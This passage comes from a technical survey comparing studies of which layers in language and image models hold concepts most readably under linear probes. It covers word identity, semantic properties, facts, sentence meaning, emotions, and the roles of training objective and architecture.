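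Linear probes identified the lexeme with 80–100% accuracy in the early layers of the English models, but accuracy fell with depth. The decline was steepest in encoders and mildest in large autoregressive models. In Turkish, accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Inflection stayed readable in every layer, at about 90–100% in English and 80–90% in Turkish. This may be because a model that writes "walked" must produce an ending that fits the sentence.

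Selectivity was 0.4–0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. Li and Subramani attribute most of the probes' success with lexemes to surface correlations. However, their design makes low selectivity likely for lexemes, because a probe can solve their control task, like Hewitt and Liang's, by recognising the word form, which is also enough to identify the lexeme. The result is therefore consistent with an early layer that represents the exact word very clearly.

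Rizwan, Haider and colleagues found a different curve in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They trained probes to recover the exact input token from a layer's activations at that token's position in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models specialised in comparing texts. Each probe maps those activations to a vector and picks the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The token was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest at about mid-depth. It became easier to recover after that, though not as easy as at the start, then got harder again near the output.

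The steady decline and the partial recovery may both be real, because the probes had different tasks. Li and Subramani's probes predicted a word's dictionary form, while Rizwan and colleagues' predicted the exact token from the whole vocabulary. The models also differed. Li and Subramani averaged their main curves over groups of models, which can flatten a dip that occurs at different depths in different models. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

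Both curves start high and end low, so the claim that surface form is clearest at both ends of a language model needs some qualification. In an autoregressive model, the current word is clear near the input and the next word is clear near the output.

### Properties of a word's meaning

Tikhomirova and Wulff studied 58 word properties in five encoders and five autoregressive models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Word frequency was readable in early layers, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning were most readable in later layers. The rank correlation between models' orderings of the 58 properties was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. The correlations remained when they left out properties calculated from text collections, such as frequency, so word counts alone do not explain the shared order.

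The best layer also depends on how a researcher obtains the activations for a word. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared three methods:

isolated: h_ℓ(w, no context)

template: h_ℓ(w, "What is the meaning of the word w?")

averaged: (1/50) Σ_i h_ℓ(w, s_i)

Here w is the word and s_1 to s_50 are sentences from the web that contain it. If the word has several tokens, all three methods average over them.

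Either kind of context made every property easier to read. The median rise in selectivity was 0.112, on a scale based on the share of variance that the probe predicts. Selectivity peaked later and more sharply for words in isolation than for words in context, whose curves were nearly flat. The choice of method changed the results about as much as the choice of model. A study that feeds in single words could therefore conclude that meaning appears late, while a study that gives the same model words in context finds it through much of the network.

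No property in any model was most selectively readable at the final layer. In autoregressive models, the best layer for a property was in the last fifth of the network only 0.86% of the time, far less often than in encoders. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that this difference reconciles earlier results. The studies that found a steady progression from surface to meaning mostly used encoders, while those that found a peak in the middle mostly used autoregressive models. Individual models can differ more than the two types do. The encoder RoBERTa had a broad curve across layers and the autoregressive Qwen3-32B had a sharp peak in the middle, but some autoregressive models had curves as broad as those of encoders.

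Comparisons with people also favour layers before the last. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, found that models arrange colours, pitches, emotions and tastes in a human-like way in only part of the network's depth. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching, and concluded that the evidence supports an advantage for intermediate layers. In 22 of these studies, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the brain recordings, which amounts to a linear probe with brain activity in place of a human label.

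### Facts before the words that state them

A fact can be read from the middle layers before the corresponding word has a high score as the next token. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, showed this in Llama models for the first 50 chemical elements. They wrote 11 versions of prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is", recorded the activations at the last token, and trained a linear regression at each layer to predict the attribute's value. The predictions were already good in the middle layers.

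They then applied the model's own output matrix to every layer to see which token each layer would produce if it were the last. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer, "12", entered the 50 most likely tokens only much later. Simple tokens such as spaces and "and" appeared earlier. Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers hold the fact and the later layers turn it into language.

Part of this gap comes from the difference between the two methods. The regression was fitted separately to each layer, whereas the output matrix is fixed and suits only the last layer. A layer may represent "12" in a form that the output matrix cannot use yet. The comparison therefore shows how early the fact can be decoded and how late it is in the right form for output, but it is uncertain at what depth the form changes. The output test also used only one prompt.

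The layer at which an attribute first becomes readable also depends on which token position the researchers read. The prompt ends with "is", and this last position can contain no information about magnesium until attention copies it from the earlier token. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 70B, activations at the last position grouped by the wording of the prompt rather than by element. An attribute might be readable earlier at the element's own position. A probe could also score well by recognising the element instead of its atomic number if prompts about the same element appear in both the training and test data.

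An intervention gives some evidence that the middle layers represent the numbers in an order the model can use. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, Lei and Cooper replaced the layer 20 activation at the last token. They calculated the replacement from the activations for other elements, assuming that the elements lie along a spiral that turns with their column in the periodic table. The model then gave an atomic number within 2 of the correct one for 72% of elements. Assuming a straight line instead gave 38%, and shuffling the atomic numbers gave 10%. But the spiral also gave 48% for prompts about plain numbers, which have no columns, so not all of its success comes from knowledge of chemistry.

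### What stays readable in the last layers

Lei and Cooper also changed the expected next token while keeping the fact the same. The next token should be the answer after "The group of Mg is", but is more likely to be a word such as "The" after "What is the group of Mg?" (an element's group is its column in the periodic table). In the late layers, the group was much harder to read after questions than after unfinished statements. This gap widened with depth and was larger in smaller models.

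This is unusually direct evidence about late layers, because the model and the concept are the same in both conditions. It fits the idea that a concept stays readable in the last layers when the next token depends on it and fades otherwise. The same idea explains the results for facts that a prompt did not ask for. Up to the middle layers, a probe could read an element's group just as well from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about the group itself. In the late layers, the group became much harder to read from the atomic-number prompts.

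Late layers also behave differently in encoders and autoregressive models when researchers measure change directly, without probes. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) followed the main directions along which activations vary from layer to layer, in 31 models on 30 sets of text. It treated these directions as points on a path and located the path's sharpest bend. On average, the bend came at a relative depth of 0.56 in encoders, 0.78 in ordinary autoregressive models and 0.89 in autoregressive models adapted to compare texts.

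A sharp bend means that the representation is being reorganised, but a concept is not necessarily easier or harder to read there. In autoregressive models the bend comes late, which fits the steep loss of readable word properties in their last layers. The final layer is therefore not necessarily the safest place for a probe used as a monitor.

### Sentence meaning and the dip in the middle

The strongest challenge to the middle view comes from tests on whole sentences. Besides recovering tokens, Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a layer groups sentences by meaning or by wording. Each test has an anchor sentence a, a paraphrase p and a distractor d that shares most of the anchor's words but has a different meaning. For example, "The dog chased the cat" could have the paraphrase "The cat fled from the pursuing dog" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". A layer passes if the two sentences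 with the same meaning are the closest pair:

distance(a, p) < min(distance(a, d), distance(p, d))

The models separated paraphrases from distractors poorly in their middle layers. When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, the success rate often dipped in these layers and recovered in the upper ones. When they used only the last token, it stagnated or rose slowly in the middle layers. With both methods, the models became more reliable only in the later layers.

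Rizwan and colleagues then tested every layer on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection of text-comparison tasks. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose from the early layers, fell or levelled off at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6, and rose again. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores mostly rose. *Layer by Layer*, by contrast, reports that intermediate layers often do better than the last on such tasks. The only shared conclusion is that the final layer is a poor default.

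These results seem to contradict those of Tikhomirova and Wulff, who found the properties of words readable through much of the network and hardest to read near the end, though both studies used models from the Gemma 3 family. The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. A probe can read a property of one word, such as the emotional tone of "funeral", at that word's position. The meaning of "The cat chased the dog" depends on how the words combine, so a single vector for the sentence has to preserve who chased whom.

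The method of comparison also matters. A trained probe can ignore every direction in the activations except those that carry the concept, whereas a plain distance between two sentences counts all directions. If a few strong directions reflect word choice, two sentences with the same words will be close even when a probe can tell their meanings apart. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the dip also appeared in classification, where the benchmark trains a small linear classifier on each layer.

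Compression could also explain the dip in most of the models, but a dip can occur without it. In those models, the activations varied along the fewest directions around the middle layers, and such a narrow representation could blur both wording and meaning. A similar dip appeared in a model in which every token can attend to the whole text, even though its activations did not narrow in this way.

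Instruction tuning mainly changed the upper half of the network. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions had almost the same success rates up to mid-depth, after which the tuned versions improved faster. Models trained to compare texts were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They still did poorly when it differed only in a colour, a size or the relation between two things, so even their late layers remained sensitive to shared wording.

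### Kinds of task and the limits of layer rankings

In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (2026), Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognise which of 16 kinds of task a prompt contained. Some kinds, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable in earlier layers than others. The models differed most in their late layers, where the probes' accuracy dropped for Mistral-7B, while their confidence became more concentrated for Llama-8B.

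Bouwens and Jin and colleagues tested different concepts under the name "reasoning". Bouwens's probes had to recognise that a prompt was a logic problem, which may be possible from its vocabulary, and they succeeded in early layers. Jin and colleagues' probes had to predict the correct answer, and they succeeded only in deeper layers. The results are compatible because a model can represent the type of a problem long before it represents the solution.

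The study used only 215 prompts, about 13 for each kind of task. With 16 kinds to rank, it could reliably detect agreement between models only if the rank correlation was about 0.65 or higher. Bouwens therefore drew conclusions about early, middle and late stages rather than exact layers.

The exact rankings also depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations before probing, a step that many studies mention only in passing. Bouwens normally standardised them, which puts every dimension on a similar scale. The ranking from raw activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from standardised activations. Scaling each example's activations to the same total length instead gave a correlation of 0.101.

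Li and Subramani's measurements suggest why the scale of activations could matter so much. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest activations reached about 8,000, whereas in Llama 3 8B they stayed around 30 to 40. Without standardisation, a few enormous values can dominate a probe's input or the distance between two examples. They can also account for most of an activation vector's length, so dividing by that length shrinks all the other values. Two researchers who scale the same activations differently could therefore find different best layers for the same concept.

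## The view that a concept has no single layer

In both the late view and the middle view, each concept is clearest at one layer or a short run of layers. Some researchers instead think that a concept develops through much of the network and that the "best layer" shows one stage of this process. In a transformer, a probe at layer 15 also reads what layers 1 to 14 have added to the residual stream. The concept is easiest to read at the layer with the highest probe score, but it may have formed gradually or more than once.

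This view draws on two kinds of curve. Some have several peaks, which suggests that a concept takes different forms at different depths. Veo3's alignment with captions, for example, peaks twice. Other curves are nearly flat, which suggests that the same information is available throughout the network. Li and Subramani could read English inflection at every layer, and some programming concepts can also be read at every layer.

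### Several peaks for one concept

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) offers the most explicit version of this view. Henry, an independent researcher, studied seven concepts in 35 language models from eight families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 250 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. Henry recorded the activations at the last token of each text and calculated three quantities for every layer ℓ.

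Separation measures how far apart the two groups of texts are, relative to the spread within each group:

S(ℓ) = ‖m_A − m_B‖ / √(½(V_A + V_B))

Here m_A and m_B are the average activations of the two groups, and V_A and V_B are the variances within them, summed over all dimensions. Coherence is the share of the total variance that lies along the single strongest direction:

C(ℓ) = λ_1 / Σ_i λ_i

The λ_i are the variances along the main directions of both groups pooled, in descending order. Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after averaging S over three neighbouring layers to give S̄:

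v(ℓ) = S̄(ℓ) − S̄(ℓ−1)

A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers around one peak of S, between the low points on either side. A concept's zones together cover every layer of the network. Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept per model. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, separation for the concept of temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12.

A concept's direction also differs between its peaks. In 34 cases with more than one peak, Henry compared the direction from one group's average to the other's at the shallow and deep peaks. The cosine between them averaged 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, where 1 means the same direction and random directions give about 0.02. A companion paper, Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), found that the direction also turns within a zone, with an average cosine of 0.285 between its first and last layers. By comparison, two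 estimates from separate halves of the data at the peak layer had a cosine of about 0.97. Estimates are least noisy at that layer, so noise may account for part of the apparent turning. Even so, a probe trained at one layer is unlikely to work unchanged at a distant one.

The number of peaks depends on how far a bump must stand out to count as one. In GPT-2-XL, Henry found ten zones for the seven concepts when a peak had to stand out by only 0.5% of the highest separation. With a threshold of 10%, there were seven, one for each concept.

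A dip in S also doesn't necessarily mean that a concept is harder to decode. Suppose that one dimension holds the concept, with averages of +1 and −1 for the two groups and a variance of 0.01 within each. A second dimension is unrelated to the concept, and its variance is 0.99 in the first layer, 99.99 in the second and 0.99 in the third. S is then 2, 0.2 and 2, which gives two peaks. A linear probe that gives the second dimension no weight is almost perfectly accurate in all three layers. Henry acknowledges that S doesn't always track linear separability, and that a few very large dimensions can dominate the variance.

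### Failed predictions and retracted claims

Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis, and the second version of the paper, from August 2026, confirms none of them.

| Prediction | Outcome in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Intervening in the middle of a zone works best | Not supported |
| Concepts form in a similar order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Too few concepts for a test |
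| Concepts whose words resemble each other fade more after their zone | Not testable, because concepts usually have several zones |
| Representations of a concept in different models match best at similar depths | Left to later work |
| Shallow peaks reflect single words and deep peaks reflect combinations | Not supported |
| The number of peaks depends on architecture more than size | Undecided |

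In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removing a concept's direction worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed. Removal did the least damage to other abilities in late layers, so those were the best place to do it.

The second failure shows how much the result can depend on how depth is defined. The median rank correlation between each model's order of concepts and the common order was 0.473 in the first version and is 0.05 in the second. It rises to 0.43 if a concept's depth is defined as that of its tallest peak, instead of the zone with the highest combined score for height, coherence and width.

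In version 2, Henry also lowers the average number of zones from 3.4 to 2.20 and withdraws the claims that a concept switches abruptly between its two forms, that the type of attention determines where to extract a concept, and that the effect of instruction tuning depends on how the base model already arranges its concepts. Henry sets out these corrections openly, but is the sole author of both this work and the larger study cited as a check on it. The work is reasonable evidence that separation often has more than one peak, but weak evidence for the exact number or position of the zones.

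### 175 concepts at every depth

The flattest curves come from Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*. They tested 175 concepts, including animals, metals, emotions and parts of grammar, in four language models with 32 to 64 layers. They ran every token in the vocabulary through each model by itself, after the usual marker for the start of a text, and kept only the sign of each number in the residual stream. For each concept, they drew up a list of example tokens and scored every dimension d by how well its sign picked them out:

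score_d = (1 + |p_d − q_d|) / 2

Here p_d is the share of the concept's tokens for which dimension d is positive, and q_d is the share for all other tokens. If a dimension is positive for 90% of animal tokens and 15% of the rest, its score is 0.875. A concept's score is the highest score of any dimension.

This score, averaged over the concepts, stayed between 0.848 and 0.915 at every layer of all four models and varied by no more than 0.056 within any one model. At every layer, at least 98% of the concepts had a dimension that scored 0.75 or higher. Random lists of tokens seldom scored above about 0.65, and untrained versions of three of the models averaged 0.60 to 0.68, so searching thousands of dimensions does not by itself explain the scores.

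Nalagatla and colleagues also looked for concepts without using any labels. They took a fixed set of starting tokens, found the tokens with the most similar sign patterns, and split these neighbours into groups. A group counted as a concept if its members shared more signs than chance would explain. In all four models, the number of concepts was high near the input, fell to its lowest point at 22–33% of depth, and then recovered.

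Both results can be true because the first search uses labels that show which tokens belong together. Suppose a layer has 2,560 dimensions, and 40 of them have the same sign for nearly all animals. Given a list of animals, a researcher can find those 40 and ignore the rest. Without the list, the similarity between tokens depends on all 2,560 dimensions. If most of the other dimensions reflect spelling or language, the nearest neighbours of "dog" may not be animals, in which case no animal group appears. The trough means that groups stand out less clearly in those layers, even though a labelled search still finds them.

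The flat curve is less surprising given that a token alone determines whether the concept applies. "Dog" is an animal word before any layer runs, and the embedding table alone was enough to detect nearly all 175 concepts. The result shows that later layers preserve these categories, but it can't show at what depth a model computes something that depends on context.

The same study also compared how well ambiguous words such as "seal" matched a concept in two sentences. The match was better in the sentence with the relevant meaning in 69–83% of cases, so the signs reflect context to some extent. The study then followed the prompt "the capital of France is" through a model by finding the tokens whose patterns were closest to that of the last position. The topic was readable almost from the start, with "capital" and "city" appearing by 12% of depth and several capital cities by 38%. The answer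 had a fairly clear onset, with "Paris" becoming dominant only near 75%.

### Emotions in Claude and in open models

Concepts can also keep the same relations to one another while the activations themselves change. The most extensive study of this kind is *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, in which Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. They used 205,200 short stories, each about a character with one of the emotions. For each emotion e, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

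v_e = m_e − (1/171) Σ_j m_j

They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text. Hollowell (2026) reports in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that the strongest direction of variation among the 171 emotion vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). These figures come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The overall arrangement of the emotions was stable from the middle layers to the late ones, but arousal was split between the second and third directions in proportions that changed with the layer.

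Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, an open model with 46 layers, using newly generated stories of the same design. The first row of the table uses the average of the stories' word embeddings, without running any layer. Similarity measures how closely all the distances between emotions in each row match those at layer 31.

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
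|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 0.882 | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

The arrangement hardly changes between layers 27 and 40, which agrees with the results for Claude. The high similarity in the early layers is less impressive, because the embeddings score almost the same. The stories avoid naming the emotion, but a story about fear still contains other words that go with fear. Arousal is mostly absent from the embeddings and becomes clear only from layer 27, so the network seems to compute it from context.

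Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found less stability in two smaller models. In Apertus-8B, the strongest direction had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, then passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation reached 0.83 at layer 16 of 42 with one set of stories, but with another set it had fallen nearly to zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions in this model changed only gradually, with a similarity of at least 0.73 between any two layers.

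Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4-E4B keeps the information about valence but changes the direction that represents it. This is plausible, since they tested only the strongest directions and valence could have moved to a weaker one. A probe trained on valence ratings at each layer would show whether it did. The study also had only nine stories per emotion in each set, compared with 1,200 in Hollowell's.

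### The case for using one layer

Researchers who pick a best layer can reply that many flat curves come from easy datasets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a classifier using only word and word-pair counts detected both toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with AUROC scores of 0.90 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If individual words such as insults are enough to identify a concept, it will be readable at any layer that encodes those words. For sentiment, which depends more on how words combine, the classifier reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used a model's activations.

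*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces the same effect in Gemma-2-2B. A small set of early-layer features that respond to particular words largely explained a toxicity probe's confidence at all 25 layers tested. The residual stream carried those features forward, so the probe's success at many depths was not evidence of many separate steps.

In practice, one layer is often enough. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that the best single layer for judging whether a statement is true lay at 64–80% of the model's depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labelled examples, using that layer instead of the last layer lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. The exact choice matters little when a probe is about equally accurate across many layers. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for the emotion in a text was most accurate at layer 11 but did about as well anywhere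 from layer 8 to layer 17.

Choosing the layer with the highest score can also exaggerate how good that layer is, since some layers will do well by luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this by choosing each layer on one part of the data and testing it on another, and found that the usual method inflated accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. Other choices can matter much more than the layer. In a comparison of 2,000 probes for deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance to the design of the system prompt.

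Henry's own control is also evidence for choosing a layer simply by depth, since going deeper helped but locating the zones gave no clear further advantage. Removing a concept's direction just after each zone reduced the final separation more than removing it at the zone's peak in 341 of 493 cases. Removing it just after the zone was better than removing it at other layers of similar depth in only 263 cases, which is close to chance.

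Combining layers sometimes helps. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports gains of 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports more mixed results from comparing a probe at a relative depth of 0.8 with one that used all layers. The all-layer probe was better at predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.818 against 0.779, but slightly worse at detecting unsafe answers. Unlike the single-layer probe, it also took its input as distances to a set of reference examples, so the gain may not come from the extra layers.

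### How to tell a spread-out concept from an easy one

Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal whether a probe relies on surface cues, so *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a second control, the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples. A harder test uses examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such requests to test how well probes on Llama 3.1 8B could predict what capabilities each request required. The probes beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of capability.

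To settle a question about depth, researchers would need to run such a test at every layer. For example, the concept could be whether the dog is the one doing the chasing:

| Sentence | Is the dog chasing? |
|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat. | Yes |
| The cat chased the dog. | No |
| The cat was chased by the dog. | Yes |
| The dog was chased by the cat. | No |

Each "yes" sentence has a "no" partner with exactly the same words, so word counts can't distinguish the two. The order of the animals isn't enough either, because the dog comes first in one "yes" and one "no". The answer depends on both the order and the form of the verb, as the exclusive-or depended on two bits. To answer correctly for verbs it has not seen, a probe that reads the activations at the full stop would have to rely on the network having already combined order and verb form.

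If accuracy on such sentences is high from the early layers onwards, the concept is readable at most depths. If it stays near 50% until the middle of the network, while accuracy on ordinary sentences is high throughout, the early layers' accuracy on ordinary sentences came from surface cues.

Even if probes scored about the same at every layer on the hard sentences, the layers could hold either copies of one result or different parts of the concept. Researchers could tell which by training one probe on several layers together and comparing it, on new examples, with the best single-layer probe of similar size. The combined probe should score higher if the layers hold different parts, but copies would add little.

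## What decides the depth: training objective, architecture or distance from raw data

In the VGG-16 scene classifier, the number of units matching object concepts was highest at the last convolutional layer, but in a Progressive GAN generator it was highest about a third of the way through. The two networks differ in their training, their architecture and whether pixels are the input or the output, and any of these differences could explain why the peaks are at different depths.

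The autoregression explanation attributes the depth to the training objective. To predict the next item, a network has to condense the earlier ones and then turn the result into one specific prediction. On this account, concepts are clearest where the condensing ends. Every autoregressive network, whether it works on text or images, should therefore have its clearest concepts in the middle layers, and networks trained in other ways should not.

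If architecture decides the depth, the peak depends on the network's design, such as the width of its layers or how its positions exchange information. Networks with the same design should then peak at the same depth, even if they are trained differently.

According to the distance explanation, abstract concepts are clearest in layers far from any end of the network that handles raw data, such as pixels or individual words. A classifier has raw data only at its input, so its concepts should be clearest in late layers. A GAN generator has raw data only at its output, so its concepts should be clearest before the layers that render the picture. Language models and diffusion models have raw data at both ends, so their concepts should be clearest somewhere between the two ends.

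The distance explanation is inferred from remarks about separate kinds of network, and the researchers who made those remarks did not test it as a whole. Bau and colleagues describe a GAN generator's architecture as the reverse of a classifier's. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an image transformer may work like an encoder joined to a decoder, even though it is a single stack of identical layers. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model in the same way, with an encoder half that turns the noisy picture into a representation and a decoder half that turns the representation into the output.

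### Three kinds of language model

The main case for autoregression comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which compares BERT with Pythia and Mamba. Pythia is a family of autoregressive transformers. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary instead of using attention. Both models learn to predict the next token.

They tested every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, covering classification, sentence similarity, clustering, reranking and matching pairs of texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. Picking the best of many layers could produce a 2% gain by chance, but is very unlikely to produce one of 16%.

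To find out why, Skean and colleagues measured how widely a prompt's activations spread at each layer. Let Z hold the activations at one layer, with one row per token. The matrix K = ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens, and its eigenvalues λ_i give the size of the activations along their main directions. The entropy is:

S_α(Z) = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ_i (λ_i / Σ_j λ_j)^α

They mostly set α to 1, where the entropy is the limit −Σ_i p_i log p_i, with p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j. Suppose the activations have four main directions. If each holds a quarter of the total, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one holds 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

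Entropy fell sharply in Pythia's middle layers and stayed high throughout BERT. Skean and colleagues attribute the difference to training: BERT processes the whole text at once, which makes discarding information less necessary, while Pythia filters out details in its middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened as training went on. In the text, they describe Mamba as flatter than Pythia, but in one caption they describe it as changing markedly, like Pythia.

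However, entropy can dip without the network filtering anything out. The formula uses the activations at their original scale, so a few enormous values, like those Li and Subramani measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, can account for nearly all of K and lower the entropy by themselves. Skean and colleagues traced most of the drop to the points where a layer's output joins the residual stream, and found only mild compression in the outputs themselves. That would fit a few large values building up in the stream.

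Middle layers can also be useful without a deep dip in entropy, as in BERT, which is not autoregressive but still gets better task scores from its middle layers. Mamba has the same training objective as Pythia, so if its curves really are flatter, this suggests that architecture affects the dip. Autoregression can therefore explain at best how strongly Pythia compresses, not why middle layers are useful in all three models. The distance explanation predicts a middle peak in all three, because each has words as both input and output.

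Skean and colleagues did find that entropy and several related measures correlated strongly with task scores across the layers of one Pythia model. This is weak evidence that compression causes the peak, since quantities that change smoothly with depth will often correlate. Two adapted versions of Llama 3 8B let every token attend to the whole text, but the version trained without labels had higher entropy than the original model, and the version given further supervised training had lower entropy. This makes a simple link between attention and compression doubtful.

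### Images as a second test

Transformers can learn from pictures in several ways, so image models offer a way to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Chen and colleagues shrank pictures to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, reduced the colours to 512, and trained transformers called iGPT to predict each pixel from the earlier ones, row by row. In iGPT-L, which has 48 layers, the accuracy of linear probes for object categories rose until about the middle and then fell. Using the last layer instead of the best one lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 points. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Image GPT*, describes the rise as sharp and the decline as mild.

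Chen and colleagues propose that each position in iGPT first gathers information from its surroundings into a more global representation of the image, and that the later layers then use this representation to predict the next pixel. All layers of iGPT have the same width and pattern of connections, so the architecture does not distinguish the middle layers from the others.

*Vector-Quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) found a similar curve after replacing pixels with image tokens. A separate network converted each picture into 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192, and a transformer called VIM learned to predict the next token. The best layer for recognising objects was again typically near the middle. A linear probe on VIM reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.3% for iGPT-L, although VIM also saw far more detailed pictures.

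AIM, from Apple, is a larger and more recent model of this type. El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, trained it to predict the pixels of the next patch by minimising the squared error:

(1/K) Σ_k ‖x̂_k − x_k‖²

Here K is the number of patches, x_k is the actual patch and x̂_k is the prediction. They then froze the network and trained attention probes to recognise ImageNet categories. In all four sizes of AIM, from 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, an earlier layer did better than the last, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. In the largest, accuracy reached 84.0% at layer 20 of 32, a relative depth of 0.63, then declined gently to 82.4% at the last layer.

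Skean and colleagues set AIM beside four image transformers that are not autoregressive. They probed every layer of each on ImageNet.

| Model | What it learns to produce | Accuracy with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Human labels | Rises to the last layer |
| DINOv2 | Targets from its own slowly changing copy | Rises to the last layer |
| BEiT | Tokens for hidden patches | Rises to the last layer |
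| MAE | Pixels of hidden patches | Rises to the last layer |
| AIM | Pixels of the next patch | Peaks at an intermediate layer |

AIM had a dip in entropy like Pythia's. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training is the main cause of the middle peak, whether a network works on text or images.

The comparison is suggestive, but AIM is the only autoregressive model in it, and the five models differ in size and training data as well as objective. More importantly, iGPT, VIM and AIM all take in raw or nearly raw data and have to produce it, so they should also peak in the middle if distance from raw data decides the depth. El-Nouby and colleagues attribute AIM's peak to the generative nature of its training, which differs from recognising objects. That explanation would apply to any network that has to produce pixels, in whatever order.

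AIM's design provides some support for this broader reason. During training, a prediction head of 12 further blocks sits on top of the transformer, and the researchers discard it afterwards. In a small version of AIM, a linear probe on the transformer's last layer reached 64.0% accuracy with no head, 65.3% with a head of six blocks and 70.0% with the full 12. El-Nouby and colleagues suggest that the head takes over the low-level work of predicting pixels, so the transformer's last layers can represent something more abstract.

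Which layer is last also depends on whether the discarded head is counted. If each of its blocks counts as a layer, the largest AIM had 44 layers in training, and its best layer lies at a relative depth of 0.45 instead of 0.63. The lower figure is only a rough guide because the head's blocks are narrower than the transformer layers and have no attention.

### Networks that fill in hidden pieces

MAE can still fit the distance explanation, even though it learns to produce pixels and its accuracy rises to the last layer probed, because that layer is not where the network ended in training. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes MAE as two transformers. The encoder receives only the visible patches, usually a quarter of the picture. The decoder receives the encoder's output together with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts their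 pixels. Researchers discard the decoder after training, so those who probe "MAE" test only the encoder and not the layers that turn its output into pixels.

Kaiming He and colleagues varied the number of decoder blocks while keeping a 24-layer encoder. They measured ImageNet accuracy both with a linear probe on the frozen encoder and after further training of the whole encoder on labels.

| Decoder blocks | Linear probe | After further training |
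|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

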